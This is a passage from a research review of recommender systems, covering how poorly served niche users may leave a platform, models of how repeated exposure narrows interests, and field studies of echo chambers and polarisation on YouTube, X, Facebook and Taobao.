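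The abandoned group can be the majority. If type 1 users make up a share q of the population, always showing category 1 gives an average of 19q + 0.11(1 − q) likes per user, and always showing category 2 gives 3.76q + 4.26(1 − q). The first average is higher whenever q exceeds about 21.4%. At 22%, the averages are 4.27 and 4.15, so always showing category 1 scores higher even though it drives away nearly all of the other 78% of users. The result depends on how much longer the system can keep a user by specialising, so a minority with strong, predictable tastes could be served at the majority's expense.

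The choice also depends on the period over which retention is measured. With equal numbers of each type, 80% of users remain after one recommendation from category 2, compared with 52.5% after one from category 1. Category 2 keeps more users through the fourth recommendation, after which category 1 keeps more. A team would therefore choose the policy that serves both groups if it measured short-term retention, but the one that drops type 2 if it measured retention over a longer period.

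The example is deliberately extreme. Real users tolerate some bad recommendations, and a system that recognises returning users can learn which type they are. Simply asking users at the start which category they prefer would remove most of the conflict. The conflict is probably worst for new and anonymous users, about whom the system knows least.

Other retention targets favour badly served people. Ute, Ichimura and Saito (2026), in *Not All Matches Are Equally Valuable*, studied Wantedly Visit, a job site that recommends candidates to recruiters. Candidates with very few recent matches were much more likely to leave than others, while further matches made little difference for candidates who already had several. The paper's target was to reduce the number of people below a minimum number of matches, rather than to maximise total matches. Keinan and Ben-Porat's objective has no such minimum,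 so it puts no limit on the benefit of keeping a satisfied user even longer.

### What platforms have reported

Shashidhar and colleagues provide the most direct field evidence on how users' tastes relate to whether they leave. They analysed about 410 million interactions on an unnamed commercial music service; two of the researchers work at Amazon Music. They classed users as niche-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with niche items, and as popular-heavy if at least 70% were with popular ones. They counted users as having left after 30 consecutive days without an interaction. Close to half of the niche-heavy users left, compared with a quarter of the popular-heavy users.

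This large difference is what one would expect if the service recommended niche music badly. Users who left also tended to click on items lower in their lists, which suggests that the ranking had put what they wanted too low. But the comparison can't establish the cause, because niche listeners may have had more music from other sources, or the catalogue may have lacked what they liked.

The niche listeners may also have been lighter users. The 30-day rule counts a long gap as a departure, and people who listen rarely often have long gaps. Someone who listens at random, on average once every 15 days, has about a 14% chance that any given gap will exceed 30 days, even if they don't intend to leave. For a daily listener the chance is practically zero. Comparing niche and popular listeners who were equally active in their first weeks would remove much of this problem.

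Shashidhar and colleagues then fitted their theoretical model to the same data and simulated it forward. The niche group left in the simulation, which shows that the fitted values fall within the range where the model predicts departure. But the model assumes that bad service makes users leave, so the simulation can't confirm it. The result is therefore weaker than they suggest when they call it concrete evidence that the model captures real bias.

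Randomised trials provide better evidence on causes, but so far little of it concerns minority users. Ute and colleagues tested their approach on Wantedly Visit for four weeks in late 2025. It ranked candidates higher if they were a plausible match and had recently received fewer than three messages from recruiters. The odds that a candidate would stop logging in were 4.3% lower in the treatment group (odds ratio 0.957). If 20% of the control group left, for example, 19.3% of the treatment group would have left. The difference was not statistically significant overall (p = 0.128) or in any subgroup.

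The design made an effect hard to detect. The researchers randomised about 6,000 recruiters but measured departures among candidates. Judging from the reported numbers, about 14,000 of roughly 27,000 candidates appeared in lists for recruiters from both groups. The analysis also included only candidates who appeared in at least one list during the test. Because the boost put more at-risk people into lists, the treatment group may have contained more people who were already likely to leave, which could have hidden a benefit. Adjusting for earlier activity probably removed some of this bias. The candidates also received too few messages, which is different from having unusual tastes.

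*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment at Netflix, with 8.56 million subscribers over 60 days in early 2025. One group kept the recommender as it was at the start, while the other received every improvement Netflix released during the experiment. The improvements raised viewing hours by 0.37% and the number of days with at least one play by 0.21%. Recommendations shifted from the most popular 5% of titles towards moderately popular ones, while the least popular half gained very little.

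This shows that better recommendations cause people to use a service slightly more. But the main results are for average engagement across subscribers, so they don't show whether anyone cancelled or whether people with niche tastes benefited. A subscriber who mainly likes titles in the bottom half of the catalogue may have noticed no improvement.

Other work measures retention or taste but does not connect the two. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) reports that changing a ranking model raised next-day retention in an online experiment. Holzleitner (2025), in *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services*, found that personalisation increased engagement in the Norwegian newspaper Aftenposten's mobile app. The trial lasted more than a month, but Holzleitner writes that nobody had yet measured whether personalisation affected how many subscribers left, which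 would take much longer. Hashimoto and colleagues asked people in a text-autocomplete study whether they would keep using the system, which measures their intentions rather than actual departures.

The field evidence therefore consists of one large observational difference between niche and mainstream listeners and several experiments on engagement or retention that do not separate users by taste. None of these studies randomly varied recommendation quality and reported how many niche and mainstream users left as a result. It is plausible that bad recommendations drive minority users away, but the size of the effect on any real platform is unknown.

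### Drawing survival curves for each group

A team with its own logs can start with survival curves, which show the share of users still active at each time after joining. It should draw a separate curve for each group and account for everyone who joined, even those who left after a few clicks. The team should assign users to groups using either answers they gave when they joined or their behaviour in the first few weeks. If it uses behaviour, each curve should start at the end of those weeks, and the team should report users who left earlier separately.

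The Kaplan–Meier method is the usual way to handle users who joined too recently for the team to know whether they will stay. It calculates the share of users who stayed through each month, counting only those the team could observe for the whole month, and multiplies these shares together. Suppose 100 niche users join and 20 leave in the first month, so 80% remain. The log covers a second month for only 40 of the remaining 80, and 10 of those 40 leave, so 75% stay. The estimated share remaining after two months is 0.80 × 0.75, or 60%. Counting 30 departures among 100 users would give 70%, which is too high because 40 users have not yet had a second month in which to leave.

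The team also has to define when a user has left. On a subscription service, it can use the date the subscription lapses. *Exploring Cumulative Effects in Survival Data Using Deep Learning Networks* (2025) uses records from the Asian music service KKBox, where a customer counts as lost after failing to renew within 30 days of expiry. A lapsed subscription is a clearer sign than inactivity, but it misses people who stop listening and keep paying. Free services have no expiry date, so the team should try several cut-offs, such as 30, 60 and 90 days of inactivity. If the gap between groups disappears at 90 days, the shorter cut-offs were probably counting infrequent users as lost.

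Comparing the curves with each group's recommendation quality will show whether badly served groups leave sooner. Other differences between the groups could still explain the pattern, so the next step is to vary recommendation quality randomly across users.

### Varying recommendation quality at random

Netflix's design is a useful model because it doesn't require making anyone's recommendations worse. Within each group, the team randomly assigns users to the current system or an improved one, so that the two versions have similar users. It then compares the two versions' survival curves.

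Suppose the improved system raises niche users' NDCG from 0.10 to 0.14, and the share who stay for 90 days rises from 60% to 64%. Mainstream users' NDCG rises from 0.40 to 0.41, and their retention doesn't change. Among niche users, each gain of 0.01 in NDCG goes with about one extra percentage point of retention. The team can use this as a rough slope for the niche retention function in the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, instead of guessing a function such as e^(−loss). The slope is only right if the gain in NDCG caused the whole rise in retention, and the new system may also have changed other things that users care about, such as variety. Testing several versions that differ in quality would show whether the relationship holds.

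Such trials must enrol many users when the group of interest is small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in retention from 60% to 62%, a trial needs about 9,300 niche users on each version. If niche users make up 1% of the service, the team has to enrol about 1.9 million people, or recruit niche users specifically. Showing that the effect on niche users differs from the effect on everyone else would take even more users. Only large platforms can run a trial like this, which may partly explain why outsiders have so little evidence.

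Trials also have to last long enough for departures to accumulate. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows that a change can increase the number of users during a test and reduce it permanently afterwards. In an invented example with the same pattern, 100 heavy users and 250 casual users join each month, and a new algorithm keeps more casual users but slightly fewer heavy ones.

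| | Heavy users | Casual users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly retention under the old algorithm | 90% | 50% | |
| Monthly retention under the new algorithm | 88% | 56% | |
| Users before the change | 1,000 | 500 | 1,500 |
| Users after one month | 980 | 530 | 1,510 |
| Users in the long run | 833 | 568 | 1,401 |

The service has ten more users after one month but about 100 fewer in the long run. Heavy users normally stay for many months, so a slightly higher monthly loss among them keeps adding up, while the gain among casual users levels off quickly. After the first month, the test looks like a success by total users, but retention by group already shows the loss of heavy users.

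## Modelling how repeated exposure can narrow a user's interests

In the retention models, users can leave but their tastes stay fixed. Recommendations may also change the tastes of users who stay. Models of this process can produce runaway narrowing, a limited shift or no lasting change, depending on a few assumptions about how people react to what they see.

### How a nearly neutral user becomes an extreme one

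De Pasquale and colleagues describe a minimal model with a single topic. A user's interest x runs from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). Each round, the system shows content with a position r, and the user's interest moves a fraction α of the way towards it:

new x = (1 − α)x + αr

The system shows r = 1 to anyone above 0.5 and r = 0 to everyone else. With α = 0.1, a user at 0.51 moves to 0.559 after one round, and a user at 0.49 moves to 0.441. Each round removes a tenth of the remaining distance to the extreme, so after ten rounds the two users are at about 0.83 and 0.17, and the gap between them has grown from 0.02 to about 0.66.

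The gap grows because the system shows users content more extreme than their current interests. If the content matched each user's interest exactly (r = x), nobody's interest would change.

De Pasquale and colleagues propose showing random content some of the time. If a fifth of the content is random, the average position shown to a user whose interest is above 0.5 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, so the user's interest fluctuates around 0.9 instead of approaching 1. More randomness brings users closer to the middle, but in their simulation it also reduced engagement.

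They suggest treating engagement as proportional to x × r. By that measure, content at r = 0 gets no engagement from anyone, so a system that maximised engagement would show r = 1 to everybody and pull all users to the same extreme. The split into two camps comes from the rule for choosing content, and this measure of engagement doesn't justify that rule.

### Conditions for runaway interest

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) separates the user's role from the system's. Jiang and colleagues use "echo chamber" for the way exposure can strengthen or weaken a user's interest, and "filter bubble" only for the system's limited selection. To study the echo chamber alone, they assume the system shows the same item forever.

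Interest in this model is a number with no upper or lower limit. Jiang and colleagues call it weakly degenerate if it keeps exceeding any given limit, even if it comes back in between. This happens if interest always has some chance of rising when it is above a certain level and some chance of falling when it is below. The condition is too easy to meet to reveal much about echo chambers. Even a user whose interest moves halfway back to neutral every round, plus normally distributed noise, meets it, because the noise will eventually push interest past any limit.

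A user's interest is strongly degenerate if it goes to plus or minus infinity and stays there. Jiang and colleagues prove that this happens if each exposure changes interest by a limited amount and reinforcement never fades. The second condition means that, on average, each exposure raises interest by at least some fixed amount once interest is high enough, and lowers it by at least some fixed amount once interest is low enough.

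In a simpler version without noise, each exposure changes a user's interest by k times its current level. After 50 exposures, an interest of 1 grows to about 11.5 if k = 0.05 but shrinks to about 0.08 if k = −0.05. The result therefore depends heavily on how the user responds to exposure, and only data on real people can show whether k is positive or negative.

### Exploration and a growing catalogue

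Jiang and colleagues then simulated a system that showed a user five of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps. A click changed the user's interest in an item by δ, and a missed click changed it by −δ. Each item's δ was drawn at random between −0.01 and 0.01. Interest runs to infinity only for items with a positive δ, although the paper says it does so for every item. For the other half of the items, a click reduces interest and a missed click raises it, so interest keeps returning towards neutral. All the recommenders except a random one still narrowed quickly to the five items that reinforced interest most.

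Exploration could speed up or slow down the process. When the researchers added a little random noise to the scores of a system that knew the user's interests exactly, the runaway growth in interest sped up. Suppose a user's interest in film A starts at 0.9 and rises by 0.002 per click, while their interest in film B starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.009. Without noise, a system that recommends one film at a time always shows A. With a little noise, it sometimes shows B, and interest in B can overtake interest in A and then grow faster. Heavy noise spreads exposure over so many items that interest in each one grows slowly.

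If the catalogue is fixed, the system must repeat some items without limit over time. If the catalogue grows, the system can cap how often each item appears. In a run of 10,000 steps, growth from 100 to 600 items was enough to stop runaway interest under random recommendations, and almost enough under UCB, an exploration method that always tries unseen items first. Thompson sampling, which explores new items less, needed five new items per step, the same number it showed at each step. Systems that showed the items with the highest known interest kept narrowing the user's interests at every growth rate tested.

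The remedy of adding new items depends on the assumption that items are unrelated, so that watching fifty heist films has no effect on a user's interest in a new one. On a real platform, a growing catalogue might not help unless the new items differ in kind from the old ones.

### Preference amplification in matrix factorisation

Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues object in *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (2021) that treating items as unrelated leaves out the basis of collaborative filtering, which uses reactions to one item to predict reactions to others. Their matrix-factorisation system keeps the items' features fixed and updates the user's weights after every reaction. It converts each score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, and shows high-scoring items more often.

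The central assumption is that users like items with positive scores more than the system predicts, and items with negative scores less. For a user of medium sensitivity (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1), the system predicts a 67% chance of liking an item that scores 0.7, but the true chance is 83%. At a score of 2, the predicted chance is 88.1% and the true chance is 88.6%, because strong opinions hardly change.

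Kalimeris and colleagues prove that such a system never settles, as long as the items' features are varied enough. The only resting point is where all the user's weights are zero, so the system makes the same prediction for every item. From any other starting point, the overall size of the weights grows at every update.

A score that grows at every update can still grow extremely slowly, and the paper leaves the speed open. In a version with one item, one feature and a learning rate of 1, a medium-sensitivity user's score rises from 0.5 to 2 in about 50 updates, which raises the predicted chance that the user likes the item from 62% to 88%. Raising the score from 2 to 3, and the predicted chance to 95%, takes nearly 8,000 more updates.

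In simulations using invented items and real film and song ratings, predicted probabilities moved towards 0 or 1, and recommendations concentrated on the items most similar to the user's initial profile. More sensitive users drifted faster, and the effect was weaker when the system updated its weights more slowly.

For users with an initial interest in a type of item, recommendations still drifted towards that type when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue, which is the opposite of crowding-out. Here every item has accurate features from the start, whereas a model trained on the six-user film table has to learn about the silent film from its only viewer.

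Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) criticise both papers in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*. They consider unlimited interest in one type of content implausible. They also point out that in the matrix-factorisation model, the system's estimate directly affects the user's true preferences, although real users see only the recommended items.

Kalimeris and colleagues also ran a three-week trial on Facebook, with 37,000 users in each group. Videos with borderline nudity had made up at least a quarter of these users' feeds, on average over a week. For the treatment group, the system cut these videos' scores by 90%. That group saw fewer of them, and its interactions with content rose by up to 2%. This is weak evidence for amplification, because if exposure had made people want these videos more, showing fewer should have lowered engagement. The feed evidently contained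 more of them than people wanted, which could happen whether or not anyone's tastes had changed.

### Boredom instead of growing liking

Psychologists have found that repetition can raise or lower liking. Curmei and colleagues cite an experiment in which people saw pictures of invented products, and each extra viewing raised their ratings by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. In another, people's happiness with a song fell by 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute into the song. Both experiments exposed people to the material for much less time than a feed would over months of use.

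*Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (Liu, Kılınç-Karzan and colleagues, 2020) models enjoyment that falls with repetition and recovers with rest. For example, a song might give 10 points of enjoyment on the first play, then 8, 7 and 6.5, levelling off at 6. If several songs are equally good and wear out at the same rate, a system that always plays the song the user would enjoy most at that moment rotates through all of them. Liu and colleagues prove that no other order gives more total enjoyment than this rotation.

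Boredom doesn't guarantee variety if one song is much better than the rest. Suppose the only alternative is worth 5 points. A system that picks the song with the highest score for the next play never plays it, because the favourite never falls below 6. Playing the alternative once would score 1 point less on that play but let the favourite recover, adding about 4 points over the following plays.

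Curmei and colleagues simulated another kind of boredom, in which people come to like content that exceeds their expectations and dislike content that falls short. When the system always picked the highest-scoring item, the user's interest grew until expectations rose to match, then collapsed, and the cycle repeated with something else. The researchers know of no psychological evidence for such cycles and suggest checking for them in platform data.

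### Content that users disagree with

De Pasquale and colleagues note that some people click on content that offends or enrages them, as well as content they agree with. If the system in the simplest model showed every user content from the opposite side, users would move towards the middle and then back and forth across it, between about 0.45 and 0.55 when α is 0.1.

*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) assumes that people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. Affinity for an item runs from −1 to 1. With a step size of 0.1, an affinity of 0.1 grows to 0.56 after 20 showings and 0.87 after 30. An affinity of −0.1 falls to −0.56 and then −0.87 over the same period, so in this model, showing people content they dislike strengthens the dislike instead of persuading them.

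Under this assumption, a population can polarise without personalised recommendations. Dean and Morgenstern cite earlier work in which a population split into two camps even though everyone saw the same content. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) found that contact with like-minded people polarised a simple social network only if people also read mixed evidence as support for their existing views.

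Personalisation could even prevent drift in Dean and Morgenstern's model. If the catalogue is varied enough and the user's initial preferences are known, the system can recommend a mix of items that leaves those preferences almost unchanged.

### Influences from outside the feed

In the simplest model, only recommendations change a user's interest. *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2018) adds a permanent pull towards the user's initial opinion, which represents past experience and the views of people they trust. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and every article takes one side or the other. In one set of simulations, each new opinion was 70% the current opinion, 15% the initial opinion and 15% the latest article's position. The system showed the side with the higher click rate 95% of the time.

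A user who starts at 0.3 ends up near 0.6 if the system settles on positive articles, and near −0.3 if it settles on negative ones. The user never reaches an extreme, but a few chance early clicks can turn a positive opinion negative. With articles chosen at random, the average opinion would be 0.15. Random selection also reduces the expected click rate, from 77% for the user at 0.6 to 50%.

The size of the shift depends on the weights. If the initial opinion counted for 5% and each article for 25%, the same user would end up near 0.8 instead of 0.6. De Pasquale and colleagues also warn that like-minded friends can drive groups apart even when each person's recommendations are varied.

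### Users who cut back on purpose

In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users*, Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025) study users who notice that content is changing their views and respond by consuming less. In their main example, a user starts fully against an issue (−1) and the system keeps showing content fully in favour (+1). Each item the user reads pulls their opinion towards +1, and each item they skip lets it return towards −1.

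The table compares three policies over blocks of eight items. Net benefit weights the share of items read and closeness to the initial opinion equally.

| Policy | Items read per block in the long run | Opinion at the end of a block | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read everything | 8 | 0.38 | −0.19 |
| Halve the number read after each block | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Read three fewer after any block that ends at least 0.1 from the initial opinion | 2 | −0.99 | 0.12 |

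The third policy keeps some of the benefit of reading and almost eliminates the drift at the end of each block. Within a block, however, the user's opinion swings unrealistically, from −0.99 to about 0.32 after two items and then back again. The policy also works only if people remember their original view, notice that it has changed and return to it when they stop reading. Someone who came to regard the new opinion as their own would have no reason to cut back.

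### What a field study could check

These models make different predictions about what happens when a platform repeatedly shows a topic to randomly chosen users.

| Test | Exposure increases liking | People get bored | An initial taste pulls people back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the topic repeatedly | Interest rises towards an extreme | Interest falls | Interest rises but levels off early |
| Stop showing it for a month | Interest stays high | Interest recovers | Interest returns to its starting point |
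| Randomly vary similar users' first recommendations, then personalise as usual | Users may move apart and stay apart | No lasting difference | Users may move apart, but only so far |

Random assignment matters because a system narrows its recommendations over time even when it is only learning a user's fixed tastes. In an ordinary log, this looks much like a user whose interests are narrowing. The study should also measure interest outside the feed, for example through surveys or searches, because clicks depend on what the system showed.

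Engagement and diversity figures can't replace these tests. Curmei and colleagues simulated a recommender that kept pushing users further in whatever direction their tastes had just moved. It scored better than a standard recommender on both measures because it kept changing what users liked.

A further test would be to show people a few items they are known to dislike. If their ratings of similar items then rise, varied recommendations could moderate their views. If the ratings fall, as Dean and Morgenstern's model predicts, adding opposing content could worsen polarisation.

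## Checking for echo chambers on real platforms

Models of changing interests give different results because they assume different reactions to repeated exposure. Researchers can observe how people react on real platforms, but most studies capture only part of the process. A study that records only what people see can reveal a filter bubble, but identifying an echo chamber also requires evidence that this exposure reinforced people's interests or views.

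The table lists the main designs, roughly in order of how much they can prove about the effects of a real platform's recommendations.

| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Compare users who follow recommendations with users who ignore them | Whether the two groups' behaviour develops differently | The groups may have differed from the start |
| Run automated test accounts | What the system recommends after a given history | The accounts have no interests or views to change |
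| Randomly vary recommendations on a copy of the platform | Whether slanted recommendations change people's choices and views | Sessions are short and the setting is artificial |
| Randomly reorder people's own feeds with a browser extension | Whether seeing more or less of certain posts changes people | It doesn't test the platform's own ranking |
| Randomly assign people to different feeds on the platform | How the platform's own ranking affects its users | Everyone still draws on the same pool of posts |

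### Shoppers who follow recommendations

Ge, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Echo Chambers in E-commerce Recommender Systems*, studied the logs of 86,192 users of Taobao, a large Chinese shopping site, from January to May 2019. They discarded the first two months so that the system had time to learn each user's preferences. They classed users as followers if they clicked something on at least 80% of the recommendation pages they saw, and as ignorers if they did so on at most 20%.

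The researchers sorted users into clusters with similar interests twice, first using each user's first 100 clicks and then using the last 100. They did the same with each user's first ten and last ten purchases. They measured how well the early and late clusters matched using the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

For clicks, the index was 0.099 among followers and 0.077 among ignorers, a statistically significant difference. For purchases, it was nearly the same in both groups, at 0.065 and 0.064. Ge and colleagues conclude that recommendations reinforce what people click on, and that the effect on purchases is weaker because income and prices limit what people can buy.

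Both groups' scores were close to zero, so most of the original clustering had disappeared within three months whether or not people followed recommendations. Followers' interests were only slightly more stable. This is a weaker finding than a narrowing of clicks, which is how the result is often described.

A second measure, which scores how compact and well separated the clusters are, is weaker evidence of reinforcement than it seems. The score fell by 48.4 on average for followers and by 51.0 for ignorers, which Ge and colleagues interpret as further support. But they used 19 to 29 clusters for followers and 15 to 25 for ignorers, and the fall is smaller when there are more clusters. At every number of clusters that the two ranges share, the score fell further for followers than for ignorers (by 52.2 and 50.7 with 20 clusters, for example). The Rand index for clicks is stronger evidence,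 since followers still score higher when the numbers of clusters match.

Ge and colleagues also checked whether the recommendations had become less varied. The average distance between recommended items fell from 1.0945 to 1.0882 for followers, a drop of 0.6%, and barely changed for ignorers. The difference is statistically significant but probably too small to have much effect on anyone's interests.

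The study can't establish the direction of causation. People with steady interests are easier to predict, so they get better recommendations and click on more of them. Even if the system had no influence on these people, they would look like followers whose interests it had reinforced.

### Test accounts on YouTube

Researchers use test accounts to keep users' own tastes out of the comparison. They play chosen videos on each account and record what the platform recommends next. On YouTube, they have mostly looked for filter bubbles and for "rabbit holes", in which recommendations become more extreme as a user keeps following them.

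*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues, 2023) used 100,000 such accounts. YouTube recommended politically agreeable videos to partisan accounts, and the share of these videos grew as right-leaning accounts followed more recommendations. The recommendations did not become meaningfully more extreme on average, but a growing proportion came from extremist, conspiratorial or otherwise problematic channels, especially for right-leaning accounts. A small share of very extreme recommendations can grow without moving the average much.

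An audit's results depend on how its accounts choose videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues gave their accounts the viewing histories of real users to make them more realistic. When an account with an extremist history switched to moderate videos, YouTube's recommendations soon became moderate too. Brown (2024), in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*, quotes co-author Manoel Ribeiro as concluding that people who followed recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they usually do. This suggests that much of the demand for radical videos comes from users, who often reach them through subscriptions or links on other sites.

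Test accounts also represent only the people researchers choose to imitate. *YouTube’s recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* describes an audit with 360 accounts, 60 for each of six political groups. Every account posed as a man aged 30 to 40, so the audit can't show how YouTube treats women, older people or anyone with unusual tastes.

### Choosing videos on a copy of YouTube

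*Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on whether slanted recommendations change people's views. The experiments used a purpose-built site that resembled YouTube and had 8,883 participants in total. One experiment was about gun control and the other three were about the minimum wage.

In the first three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each time from four recommendations. For half of the participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the other half, two did. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average. Participants answered questions about their views a week before the session and immediately after it.

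The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. Compared with people of the same ideology who got balanced recommendations, liberals chose 6 percentage points more liberal videos and conservatives chose 12 points fewer. Their views hardly changed. The only significant shifts were in one of the minimum-wage experiments, where conservatives became more conservative by 0.03 on a policy scale from 0 to 1, and moderates whose starting video was conservative became more conservative by 0.05.

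The questions were sensitive enough to detect persuasion. Liu and colleagues also randomly assigned moderates a liberal or a conservative starting video, which shifted their views. The estimated shifts were two to three times the smallest effect of slanted recommendations that the experiments could reliably detect.

In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that either became more extreme or stayed at the same level. This tested the rabbit-hole theory more strongly than YouTube itself would, because Liu and colleagues found that YouTube's real recommendations after an extreme video were slightly more moderate. They report no substantial polarising effect in any of the four experiments.

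They limit this conclusion to short exposure and two policy issues. They can't rule out effects that build up over years, or that occur in a small number of susceptible people. Both issues are also familiar, and many Americans already have opinions on them. Views on a less familiar topic might be easier to change.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) tested real feeds on X, formerly Twitter, without the platform's cooperation. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and reordered it before the participant saw it. *Science* published the study in 2025.

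A language model scored every political post for eight kinds of content, including hostility towards the other party and support for undemocratic practices. The researchers classed a post as hostile if it contained at least four of the eight. In one experiment, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feeds of the treatment group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that matched the participants' own politics. Both experiments ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three. The main outcome was how warmly people felt towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 degrees.

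| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| People who completed the experiment | 727 | 529 |
| Exposure to hostile posts, compared with the control group | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party afterwards | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% range for the change in warmth | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger reported while using the feed, out of 100 | −5.1 | +5.1 |

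Northeastern University's account of the published version also gives a change of about 2 degrees in each direction. Piccardi and colleagues compare this to roughly three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. The effect on anger had disappeared by the final survey.

This is good evidence that the content of a feed can change how people feel about political opponents within a week. The size of the effect is uncertain, since both ranges come close to zero. A 23% increase in exposure had about as much effect as a 91% reduction, which is odd, but with ranges this wide the similarity could be chance. All participants used X on a computer and already had political posts in their feeds, so the effect may be smaller among people who rarely see politics.

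The experiment does not show that X's own ranking promotes hostile posts. In the same data, political posts got more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. The reordering had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts, so a platform could perhaps show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement. Piccardi and colleagues note that a larger study might find small differences.

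### Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election

Meta, which owns both platforms, worked with academics on a set of experiments around the 2020 US presidential election. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, first measured what all active adult users in the United States saw. The median user got 50.4% of their content from friends, pages and groups that shared their political leaning, and 14.7% from those with the opposite leaning. About a fifth of users got more than three quarters of their content from like-minded sources.

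The filter bubble in these figures is mild, and most of its content is not political. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw. A post from a like-minded source could be a dog photo from a cousin who votes the same way as the user.

The experiment included 23,377 users and ran for three months. For the treatment group, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded sources down the feed. Those sources then made up 36% of what the group saw, compared with 54% in the control group. The treatment group saw more posts from the other side, but posts from politically neutral sources increased more. When people in the treatment group did see a like-minded post, they were more likely to engage with it.

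Nyhan and colleagues measured eight attitudes, including how extreme people's views were and how they felt about the other party, and detected no change in any of them. The results rule out changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The researchers didn't test the effect of increasing the like-minded content in a feed because they considered that unethical.

In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) replaced the ranked feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with reverse-chronological ones. These users spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil content. Over three months, the researchers detected no effect on polarisation or political attitudes. The change altered both what people saw and how long they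 spent on the platforms, so opposing effects could have cancelled out.

The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, an interview with Guess, adds that another experiment in the set reduced reshared posts and also left political attitudes unchanged. Meta staff were on the research team, but the academics registered their analysis plans in advance and had the final say over the text, and Meta had no right to block publication.

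### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took ranking away from people who were already using it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, also tested introducing it to people who were not. In 2023, X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned American users to one of the two for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before the study, about 1,200 of them had been using the chronological feed and about 3,760 the ranked one.

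The table gives the effects in standard deviations. Positive numbers for political views mean a shift in a conservative or pro-Russian direction.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02 |
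| Party loyalty and dislike of the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

All the effects of switching to the ranked feed were statistically significant except the one on party loyalty and dislike of the other party. For example, among people who began on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those who switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who did not switch. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no statistically significant effects.

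Three times as many people were in the switching-off part of the study as in the switching-on part, so a small sample can't explain why switching off had no detectable effect. Judging from the reported p-value, the 95% confidence interval for its effect on all political views runs from about −0.03 to 0.06. A full reversal of the effect of switching on would have been about −0.12, which is outside that range.

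Gauthier and colleagues traced part of the difference to the accounts people followed. In the group that switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one new conservative account from the researchers' list, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off did not make people unfollow accounts. Someone who follows an account found through the ranked feed therefore keeps seeing its posts after returning to the chronological feed.

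The people who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older and better educated than the others, and they may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups' backgrounds did not remove the difference between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off, but personality could still explain part of it. Most compliance was self-reported, and the results are for one platform in one summer.

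X's ranking algorithm gave Democrats slightly more opposing content, raising the conservative share of their political posts from 5.4% in the chronological feed to 9.3% in the ranked one. It gave Republicans and Independents slightly more of what they already saw, raising the conservative share from 52.4% to 54.2%. It also promoted activists from each user's own side more strongly than activists from the other side.

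Almost all of the change in views seems to have come from Republicans and Independents rather than Democrats, although the sample was too small to test this reliably. If that is right, the algorithm mainly reinforced the views of people already receptive to conservative posts, which fits the definition of an echo chamber.

### A feed at odds with its users' values

Another study of X contradicts the idea that engagement ranking gives people a feed they agree with. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024. The sample matched the population by ethnicity, gender and party. Participants reported how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal security. A browser extension collected their feeds, and a language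 model labelled the values that each post expressed.

The researchers then correlated each person's ranking of the values with the values in different sets of posts. A negative correlation means the posts tended to favour values the person ranked lower.

| Posts compared with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
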